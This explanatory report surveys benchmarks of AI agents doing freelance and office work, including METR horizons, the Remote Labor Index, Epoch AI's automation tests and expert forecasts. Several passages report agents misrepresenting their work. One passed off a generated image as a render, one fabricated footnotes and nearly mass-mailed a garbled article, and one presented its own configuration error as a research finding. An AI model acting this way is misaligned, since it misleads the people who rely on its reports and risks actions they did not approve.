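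Naam's ratios are probably too high. He didn't have METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from a general index of AI ability. Employees also sometimes ask for things that can't be done. If more than one request in five were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. Impossible requests matter much less at 50% success, though, and OpenAI's agents still fell well short of METR's horizon there.

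### From software to office work

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. *BRIDGE* (2026) objects that METR's comparisons between fields rest on assumptions made separately for each benchmark, which become less reliable as the tasks become more varied and open-ended. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, how long a project takes a person does not predict whether AI will succeed at it.

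OSWorld 2.0 allows a rough comparison with computer use. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed about two in five of the benchmark's tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its 50% horizon for computer use was therefore probably somewhat shorter than 1.6 hours. A work week is about 25 times that long. If the horizons for software and computer use both doubled every 3.6 months, computer use would be roughly a year and a half behind.

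Part of the difference comes from how much the worker already knows. METR's time limits are based on people who are new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues tested repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. At that rate, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an experienced employee about two to eight hours. An agent that could learn on the job might close some of this gap without becoming more capable in general.

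Office work is also less tidy than METR's original tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at about the same rate on them as on the tidier ones. This is good evidence that messiness alone doesn't stop progress, though a program could score the results of even the messiest of these tasks.

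AI progress may follow a different pattern on work that depends on judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and the staff found none of the tests useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those from models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time.

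The broadest evidence on office work comes from an MIT study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), which tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the O*NET database of occupations. People who worked in those occupations gave more than 17,000 ratings of the results. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the AI's success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

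METR's curve suggests that AI masters short tasks before longer ones. In the MIT study, success depended much less on task length and rose across a wide range of tasks at once. This makes a single time horizon a poor summary of office work, because a small change in the success rate can move the horizon by many hours. The weaker link to length may also explain how models in mid-2024 completed half of the study's three-hour tasks when their time horizons on software tasks were far shorter.

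Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 80–95% of the time by 2029. They expect near-perfect success to take several more years. The raters judged separate pieces of text, so the projection doesn't account for agents' difficulty keeping track of changing instructions across several programs.

Even the top of that range is too low for unsupervised work. If failures were independent, an employee who does 20 such tasks a week would have a week without failures 36% of the time at 95% success per task, and about 1% of the time at 80%. By this projection, AI in 2029 could draft most of what a remote bookkeeper writes, but someone would still have to find the one piece in 20, or one in five, that wasn't good enough to send.

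## The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on whole remote-work projects, such as making a video, a building plan or a working game. Freelancers had already completed most of these projects for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, built the index with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models. The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects in which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

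### The 240 projects

Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained, with a clear brief, a price and a finished product. For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The researchers collected 550 projects and kept 240. Of these, 207 came from Upwork freelancers, and most of the others were digital work that the team found online and used with the makers' permission.

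Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals also reported how long they took and what they earned:

| | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 11.5 hours | 28.9 hours | 450 hours |
| Price | $200 | $633 | $22,500 |

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, 3D modeling, graphic design, audio, architecture, web development and data analysis. Judges had to be able to assess the work immediately in a web browser, which favored visual and audio work. The researchers left out work that requires a team or conversations with a client, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Their list of fields covered does not include bookkeeping.

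The index also leaves out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects, so it probably understates what AI can do across the whole freelance market. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, compares the index with GDPval, an OpenAI test made up mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. In February 2026 the best AI equaled or beat the professional on 74% of GDPval's tasks, but on only 4% of the RLI projects.

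### From brief to verdict

In one project, a client wants a new bathroom and a furniture plan for an apartment. The agent receives a scanned floor plan, photographs of the rooms and extra measurements. It has to design three versions of the bathroom and provide at least three realistic images of each, along with the 3D model used to make them. It also has to draw six furniture layouts, choose one, and add plans for its lighting, electrical outlets, toilet installation and floor finishes. The scanned plan is metric, but the new layouts must be in feet and inches. The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on the project.

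The agent works alone. In the 2025 tests its instructions were not to ask any questions, so the index doesn't measure whether an agent knows when to consult the client. When the agent has finished, a judge opens its files next to the professional's and chooses one of three ratings:

1. The AI's work is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
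3. It is also better overall.

Ratings of 2 and 3 count toward the automation rate. Three people independently judge each project, and the majority decides. If the professional's version has small flaws, the judges forgive similar flaws in the AI's version. In 2025 they took only 11.4 minutes on average, because many of the AI's mistakes were obvious and one serious flaw was enough to fail a project.

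GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures. Claude Fable 5 drew a more accurate floor plan and built a more detailed model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, this was the best AI attempt, but a client still would not have accepted it. Fable 5 failed on an engagement ring for a similar reason. Its design looked good at first, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude.

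Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, so this figure is weak evidence that the judging was reliable. The team's other checks are more convincing. They re-examined every project that the judges had passed. They also reviewed comparisons from 50 randomly chosen projects and found none in which the judges had wrongly rejected the AI's work. The low scores of 2025 are therefore fairly reliable. Judging is harder now that more of the AI's work is close to the professional standard, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as this happened.

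### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The table shows the best scores at each stage, with some other recent models for comparison. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Published | AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
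| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first successes were mostly on cheaper projects. The six that Manus completed were worth a total of $1,720, or 1.2% of the price of the whole set. In 2025 agents successfully made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the music and designed Halloween advertisements for a food business. Their failures were often basic. About 36% of the deliverables were incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes, and about 18% included corrupted files.

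Sources give Fable 5's July score as either 16.1% or 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the higher figure, as does The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Decoder explains that the testers could evaluate only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The higher figure corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reports that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so the early figure was a reasonable estimate.

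Anthropic later restored access to the model, and the Center for AI Safety now reports a score of 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240. Fable 5 therefore seems to have succeeded on three of the 22 missing projects. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, showed the same score in late July, with Fable 5 in first place.

The four November scores come from Anthropic's page on Fable 5.2. The page doesn't describe the scaffold, budget or judges used for the 41.3% score. Scale Labs runs the human judging for the index and invites companies to submit models, so it may well have judged these results too.

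### How much of the gain came from better models

The testers changed the agents' working conditions several times while the models were improving. In the first tests, agents in Scale AI's own scaffold had one hour per project by default and a $30 spending limit. They rarely came near that limit, and the average attempt cost $2.34. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents' computers also lacked much of the software the projects required. The scaffold affected results too, with GPT-5 completing 1.7% of the projects through the command line and 0.8% using the screen.

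The testers then installed more software and allowed much more time. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.5 completed only 3.75% of the projects, compared with 2.08% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the original conditions. The better model and the better conditions together added less than two percentage points, so the original conditions can't have been the main reason for the low scores.

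The July tests gave agents still more help. Agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics chip when a project needed one. They ran in Claude Code or Codex, their makers' own coding tools, which the testers had extended so the agents could also use the screen. A second AI agent opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision until it approved the result or the money ran out.

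The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but did not say by how much. A critic should help most with missing parts and broken files, which were common in 2025 and are fairly easy for another agent to notice. It is less likely to fix poor design, which affected about 46% of the deliverables. Opus 4.8 scored twice as high as Opus 4.6, but it is a newer model and was also tested under the new conditions. Nobody has published a test that separates the two effects.

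Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of progress in the models, because both used Claude Code and a critic. The remaining difference was the budget limit, which was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. Fable 5 cost more per token, and the testers set both limits high enough for most projects to finish, so the extra money probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is the largest in the table, at 23 points. If Anthropic's figures for the two models come from the same conditions, nearly all of that gain came from the model itself. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token, so a fixed budget would have bought a quarter more tokens, but that seems far too little to more than double the score. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the jump either, because Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort while Fable 5.1 ran at its highest setting.

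### When AI judges the work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge. This agent opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted how strict it was until it passed about 3% of the work of four older systems, close to the human judges' 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Ratio |
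|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The automated judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones. The Center for AI Safety says this is because judging these projects takes the same skills as doing them. To discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it from several sides. An agent that can't do this reliably tends to reward work that merely looks finished. The critic in the July tests presumably had the same weakness.

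The November scores appear to come from human judges. If an automated judge with the same bias had produced them, human judges would have given Fable 5.2 only about 14–18% instead of 41.3%, and Fable 5.1 between 6% and 8% instead of 17.9%. That would put Fable 5.1 well below the 15.8% that human judges gave the older Fable 5, which seems unlikely.

### Longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety also grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals. Each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that success rates fall as tasks get longer, so the researchers did not calculate one for this index.

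Some of the shorter projects involve things AI does badly, such as transcribing music or testing a video game in real time. Some of the longer ones involve digital art or code, which an AI can produce in minutes. A professional may also spend 60 hours animating a pair of earbuds because the work has many fiddly details, even if none of them is especially hard.

The evidence is limited, because even Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects and the professionals estimated their own hours. Longer projects could also be harder for newer models. Even so, the kind of work matters more than its length. Fable 5.2 succeeds on about two-fifths of a set of projects with a median length of 11.5 hours, but this does not mean that it would succeed on about half of all freelance projects that take ten hours and fail on most that take 50.

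### What forecasters expected

The best record of what people expected is a small prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*. In early February 2026, when the best score was about 4%, traders gave these chances for the best score by the end of the year:

| Best score by December 31, 2026 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
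| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. The traders' median was about 30%, so they expected the score to rise more than sevenfold in eleven months. Fable 5.2 scored even higher. The traders gave about a 33% chance to a score of 40% or more, which gives them a Brier score of 0.45 if the November result counts.

It may not count, because the market's rules require an official result from Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety. They also require the AI to cost no more than a person would for the same work, and a budget of $150 could exceed the freelancer's whole fee on the cheaper projects. Eli Lifland, the *AI 2027* co-author, makes the final decision. The market copies its question from a survey that AI Futures Project announced in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey closed on January 25.

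In March, traders in a second, much smaller market, Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*, put a 65% chance on 2027, 19% on 2028 and 9% on 2026. These numbers are little more than the opinions of a handful of people, but 2027 now looks like a good guess.

### Extrapolating to 90%

The scores of 2.5% and 41.3% are 375 days apart. If the score grew exponentially between them, it doubled about every 93 days, and the time from 41.3% to 90% would be

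375 × ln(90 / 41.3) ÷ ln(41.3 / 2.5) ≈ 104 days

An exponential can't be right for long, because two weeks after reaching 90% it would pass 100%. A logistic curve avoids this by slowing down as it approaches the maximum. It assumes that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), grow at a constant rate. The odds were 0.026 at the start and 0.704 in November, and at 90% they would be 9. The time needed is then

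375 × ln(9 / 0.704) ÷ ln(0.704 / 0.026) ≈ 289 days

using unrounded odds. A straight line through the same two scores takes longer still:

| Curve | Days from 41.3% to 80% | Days from 41.3% to 90% | Date of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 88 | 104 | February 2027 |
| Logistic | 197 | 289 | August 2027 |
| Straight line | 374 | 471 | February 2028 |

The same two scores can therefore put the date of 90% anywhere in a one-year range, depending on the curve. Earlier scores can't show which curve is right, because an exponential and a logistic are almost identical while scores are low. An exponential through the October 2025 and July 2026 scores would have predicted about 40% for early November, and a logistic about 34%. The actual score was slightly above both, but only because of one model. The next best model scored 21.3%.

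The starting date is also uncertain. Manus produced most of its work in June 2025, four months before the researchers published its score. Measured from June, progress was slower, and the time to reach 90% rises to about 142 days on the exponential curve and 394 days on the logistic.

The logistic calculation also assumes that a score of 100% is possible. A second professional given the same briefs would probably lose some of these comparisons, since judges can reasonably disagree about a logo or a piece of music. If the highest achievable score is 85%, AI will never reach 90%, however capable it becomes.

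### Why a date for the index is not a date for jobs

None of these curves gives a date for the automation of jobs, partly because the researchers left out work that consists largely of dealing with other people, such as project management, tutoring and customer service. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than humans at such work. They also argue that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have general skills that carried over to new jobs. That may be true, but a high score on these 240 projects would be much weaker evidence of such skills than the ability to do all remote work.

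A real client would also have to check every project without the professional's finished version, which the judges can see. The experiment with the automated judge suggests that AI can't yet be trusted to do this checking.

Cost matters as well. Suppose that an attempt by Fable 5.2 costs $150, the July limit for Fable 5, and that the client hires a freelancer whenever the AI fails. Trying the AI first saves money only if the freelancer's fee is more than

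$150 ÷ 0.413 ≈ $363

That is well above the median price of $200, even before counting the client's time. If an attempt costs $50, the figure drops to about $121. Because longer projects were not harder for AI, clients have the most to gain from trying it on large, expensive projects, provided they can tell good work from bad.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks what will happen to online employment when the index reaches 80%. He expects people to find new tasks that AI can't do, but he is betting that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can find such tasks. The index's fast rise since July supports his view of the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show how quickly people find new tasks.

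Because the projects are self-contained, Brand and Burnham think high scores would at first mean that professionals hand more of the production to AI and spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. A freelance designer might then complete several times as many projects. Whether there would be fewer designers depends on how many more projects clients would order at the lower price, which the index doesn't measure.

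## Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

Employees' tasks are rarely as self-contained as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents three tasks from his own workplace and predicted when they would succeed. His colleagues later expanded this into a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports. By November the best model met about 82% of the requirements on average, but no model had done any of the tasks as well as Epoch AI expects of its staff.

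### Three tasks from one researcher's job

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Ho tested AI on tasks that mattered in his work and that he expected to be hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and counted it as done only if he would want to use the result.

The first task was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. GATE has more than 40 parameters, which visitors can change to see how the economy would grow. Claude Code had access to the research paper, the existing site and descriptions of the graphs. It quickly built a working website, but many of the new site's predictions were far from GATE's, and the site lacked the feature for comparing different settings.

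Ho then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already published about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Claude had the survey questions, the results and several older articles to learn the style from. The first draft had no graphs or links, skipped some of the questions and explained the forecasters' errors without evidence. Ho sent about 40 comments in two rounds. Claude added the graphs but made new mistakes, and Ho decided he would rather start again than fix them.

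The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working in the Chrome browser, couldn't copy the whole text at once, so it went block by block. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

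Ho gave these chances that an AI would succeed on its first try:

| Task | By the end of 2026 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE website | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

He based his forecast date for the website partly on METR's time horizons. The 50% horizon was then about six hours, and two doublings a year would bring it to about 24 hours by the end of 2026. He thought the website would take a person several days.

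He had no trend to extend for the article. He expected slower progress because good writing is hard to measure and AI companies have less to gain from it. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs, with median pay of roughly $70,000. By those figures, total pay for software engineers is about nine times that for writers.

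For publishing, Ho cited METR's finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when agents had to work through the screen, though these horizons were growing about as fast. A five-hour horizon would shrink to between 3 and 7.5 minutes. At two doublings a year, it would reach the two hours Ho requires for the job sometime in 2028, which is consistent with his date.

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks, because he would move on to whatever it still did badly. If Claude wrote better podcast questions than the staff, for example, they would focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He expects AI to become able to do large parts of his current work between 2027 and 2029, and thinks his job will last "a handful more years" after that. This suggests his job would end in the early or mid-2030s, though he gives no year or probability.

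His reasoning is a useful warning against treating a job as a short list of tasks, because people often discover the remaining obstacles only when they reach them. The same reasoning also makes his forecast hard to check, since nobody knows in advance how many obstacles there are.

### The Epoch Automation Reports

For the October 2026 report, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about as much context as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

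People graded the results by hand, using a list of what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a model's score is the share of these requirements it meets, and that a score of 100% would mean the task was fine to automate. The November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), also refers to the level of a contractor, which is a lower standard than an employee's.

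| Report | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% |

None of the six models in the November report met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the contractor standard when analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and have trouble picking out the key findings. In the October results, the leading models similarly did best at coding and data analysis and worse at designing experiments and interpreting results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

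If the two reports' scores are comparable, Anthropic's Fable models improved by 17 points in under a month while OpenAI's Astra models did not improve. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* gives Fable 5.2's index score as 174, a record at the time (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A 17-point gap on office tasks between two models with nearly the same index score suggests that the benchmarks miss abilities an employer would care about.

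### Two failures and a success

One of the October tasks involved running a small pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a manager who read only the write-up could have believed it. An employee who set the limit too low might well have noticed the mistake on seeing so many blank answers.

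Fable 5.1 failed at a design task even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style. It crammed so much information into one graphic that the point was lost, which made the graphic unusable even if all the information was accurate. A human designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

Fable 5.1 made acceptable basic charts on the first try most of the time, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test. Epoch AI now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also hides some of the progress. If the chart task had been kept and scored at 100%, with all tasks weighted equally, Fable 5.1's average would have been about 68%.

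A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to automating the work, because models probably meet the easier requirements first. For example, they can suggest promising research directions but have more trouble turning one into an experiment that somebody could run.

Epoch AI found a larger weakness when it separately tested agents on complete research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents had to invent a method of training AI that matched one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human-made method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

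### The objection to self-contained tasks

Epoch AI began testing its own work partly because it doubted what other benchmarks could show about jobs. In February 2026 Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index with two tests of office work, GDPval and APEX-Agents:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 |
| Type of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
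| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task requires | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI checks the work against a list of facts |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% |

In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a potential client. The agent receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant health standards online and produces an Excel file. A real account manager might also have to find out what the client needs, follow a company policy that nobody mentioned and revise the quote after a colleague objects.

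All three benchmarks leave out this kind of exchange, so Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores would not mean AI could do a whole profession end to end.

APEX-Agents partly addresses the objection by including duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. Scores have still risen quickly, from 30% to the 75.5% that Mercor, the company that makes the test, now lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its *APEX Benchmarks* page. Mercor has revised the test since February, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

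Ho also argues that GDPval doesn't fully reflect what matters in real jobs, because GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, yet AI's economic effects remained small. Those small effects are weaker evidence than they seem, because firms can take years to adopt a technology that already works.

The Automation Reports support the objection more directly. Fable 5.2 matches or beats the professional on 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index projects, but it met the employee standard on none of Epoch AI's tasks. A model with a 41.3% chance of success on each of 11 independent tasks would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. But the standards also differ, and Epoch AI may judge work more strictly than a freelancer's client does.

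Missing context can't explain all the failures either. GPT-6 Astra needed no information about Epoch AI to detect that a badly chosen limit had ruined its experiment. Benchmarks that gave agents a realistic office environment would still need to test their judgment.

### One small employer

Epoch AI's 11 tasks are too few to measure low success rates precisely. A model that could do one in five tasks like these would fail all 11 about 9% of the time. The tasks also cover a small part of research work. Epoch AI has separately listed more than 60 tasks in AI research and development alone.

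Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 benchmarks together cover only 924 of the 18,797 job tasks in the O*NET database, or about 5%. Epoch AI's results are probably a poor guide to most of the remaining tasks, because its staff do original research for publication. A firm that needs routine reports might accept AI's work much sooner.

Graders who know the work can catch mistakes that outsiders would miss, such as the flawed pilot experiment. But they also have their own tastes, and they may be stricter with an AI doing their job than with a colleague. Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the October work if a person had submitted it. That is a demanding standard for a first attempt, because people's drafts often need revision too. Ho says he usually gets many helpful comments on his own articles. The models in the October test got none,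 so their scores may understate how useful the models would be with feedback.

Using AI graders would make the test cheaper but probably less accurate. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval had a milder problem. According to the Center for AI Safety, it agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

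### Ho's forecasts so far

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Ho's three tasks with the newest models. If AI completes none of them by the end of December, his probabilities of 10%, 5% and 10% will have an excellent average Brier score of 0.0075. That would be little evidence about the accuracy of his later dates, because his probabilities already implied a 77% chance of three failures if the tasks were independent.

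His date for the website now looks too late. On the trend he assumed, METR's 50% horizon would have reached 40 hours around June 2027, but it reached about that length by November 2026. Moving his date seven months earlier puts it in spring or summer 2027. The Automation Reports are a reason not to move it much earlier than that, because they include building interactive data tools, and no model has met the employee standard on those.

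The publishing forecast looks even more cautious. By September the best agent was completing about two in five OSWorld 2.0 tasks, many of which are about as long as Ho's. An agent may therefore already have a reasonable chance of moving his article correctly, well before mid-2028. Ho also thought an early success might be very slow. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in simulations, down from about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

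Ho's forecast for the article task, late 2028 or early 2029, still seems reasonable because picking out the key findings is central to the task, and the models were still bad at that in November. Fable 5.2's higher average suggests that AI might manage the task sooner, but the average doesn't show how much of the improvement was in writing.

There is less evidence about his job as a whole. He expected his daily work to stay much the same for the next year or two, and so far AI has taken over only part of the chart-making in Epoch AI's test. The October newsletter that announced the first results also advertised openings at Epoch AI in research, design, product and media.

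## The 2023 forecasts for remote jobs and their revisions

*AI Timelines*, a November 2023 debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, was about remote work in general, whereas Ho forecast the end of one job at one small employer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked the three in what year AI systems would "be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", and they argued about it in writing for three hours.

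Kokotajlo's median date was 2027, Cotra's about 2037 and Erdil's about 2065, but their ranges overlapped more than these dates suggest. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace remote workers within three or four years, and about a 15% chance that it would take at least as long as Erdil's median. Erdil gave a one in three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175. Kokotajlo could easily imagine it happening in 2025, but had doubled the wait because things usually took longer than he expected.

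### The case for 2027 and the case for 2037

Kokotajlo and Cotra started from the same kind of model. It estimates how much computing power a company would need to train an AI that could do the work, and when a company could buy that much. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Both expected the AI to be a language model with a lot of engineering around it, but Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power needed was a few factors of ten lower than Cotra's.

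Kokotajlo and Cotra had once disagreed about training for long jobs. If a model has to practice on tasks that give feedback only after weeks, training it takes far more compute than teaching it to predict the next word. Kokotajlo thought nearly all the training could consist of short predictions. He suggested 100 trillion of them, plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. By 2023 Cotra largely agreed, but she thought models still had two weaknesses that would take time to overcome.

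One weakness was in learning something new from a few examples. GPT-3 could translate a sentence into French after being given two translations, but its training had already covered both languages, and the examples only established that the task was to translate. GPT-4 could learn some unfamiliar games, though Cotra still thought it was far below humans at this. The other weakness was erratic behavior in strange situations. Cotra compared this to self-driving cars, whose vision was good enough for ordinary driving years before they could handle rare events.

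Cotra expected engineers to work around both problems by training models directly on the jobs that companies wanted done. Such models would be like grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon, rather than like humans, who evolved to hunt antelope but can learn to run a company. An AI with strong instincts for coding and little of this human flexibility could still transform the economy, but engineers would have to find and fill awkward gaps in its abilities.

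Kokotajlo accepted that there would be gaps but expected companies to fill them quickly. GPT-4 was already good at coding, and he thought an AI able to replace a remote engineer at OpenAI would make the company's research on algorithms about ten times as fast. Cotra thought a tenfold speed-up would come only after researchers reorganized their work around the new systems.

Their disagreement about computing power had a large effect on the dates they forecast. In 2023 a company could train a much bigger model by spending more, and Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, growth would slow because even bigger runs would require new chip factories. An AI that needed slightly more computing power than companies could buy by 2027 might therefore arrive many years later.

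### Erdil's doubts

Erdil thought there was a 50% chance that this kind of model captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure that it did, he would have agreed with Cotra. If the model was wrong, he saw no clear route to such an AI, so he expected a very long wait.

Cotra's own odds give a rough idea of how long. She put about 85% on the milestone coming before Erdil's median date. If x is the chance that Erdil would give it by that date if the model were wrong, then

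0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × x = 0.5

and x is 0.15. His late median came mostly from thinking that, if more computing power was not enough, there was only about a 15% chance of success by the 2060s.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even when people allow for the law. Erdil applied it by multiplying the wait, which made a long forecast much longer. Kokotajlo thought the law applied to forecasts that imagine a series of steps, but not to those that extend a trend. Nobody, he reasoned, halves the slope of a steady trend in chip performance to be safe. He was willing to add a few years to his date, but not fifteen.

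### Six stages

Near the end of the debate, Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario and asked the others how each stage would change their estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. AGI is a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | November 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
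| 1. A better model that can read a screen, click and type | Early 2024 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. The company trains it as a general assistant | Mid-2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model with a better scaffold | Early 2025 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions of people use it as a coworker and assistant | Mid-2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all the AI research at one company | Early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |
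| 6. Superintelligence | Mid-2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's increase from 30% to 95% depended on his assumption that the AI in stage 5 could run almost the whole company. If it could only do the research, he would have raised his estimate slightly or not at all, because he didn't think automating research would soon lead to automating everything else.

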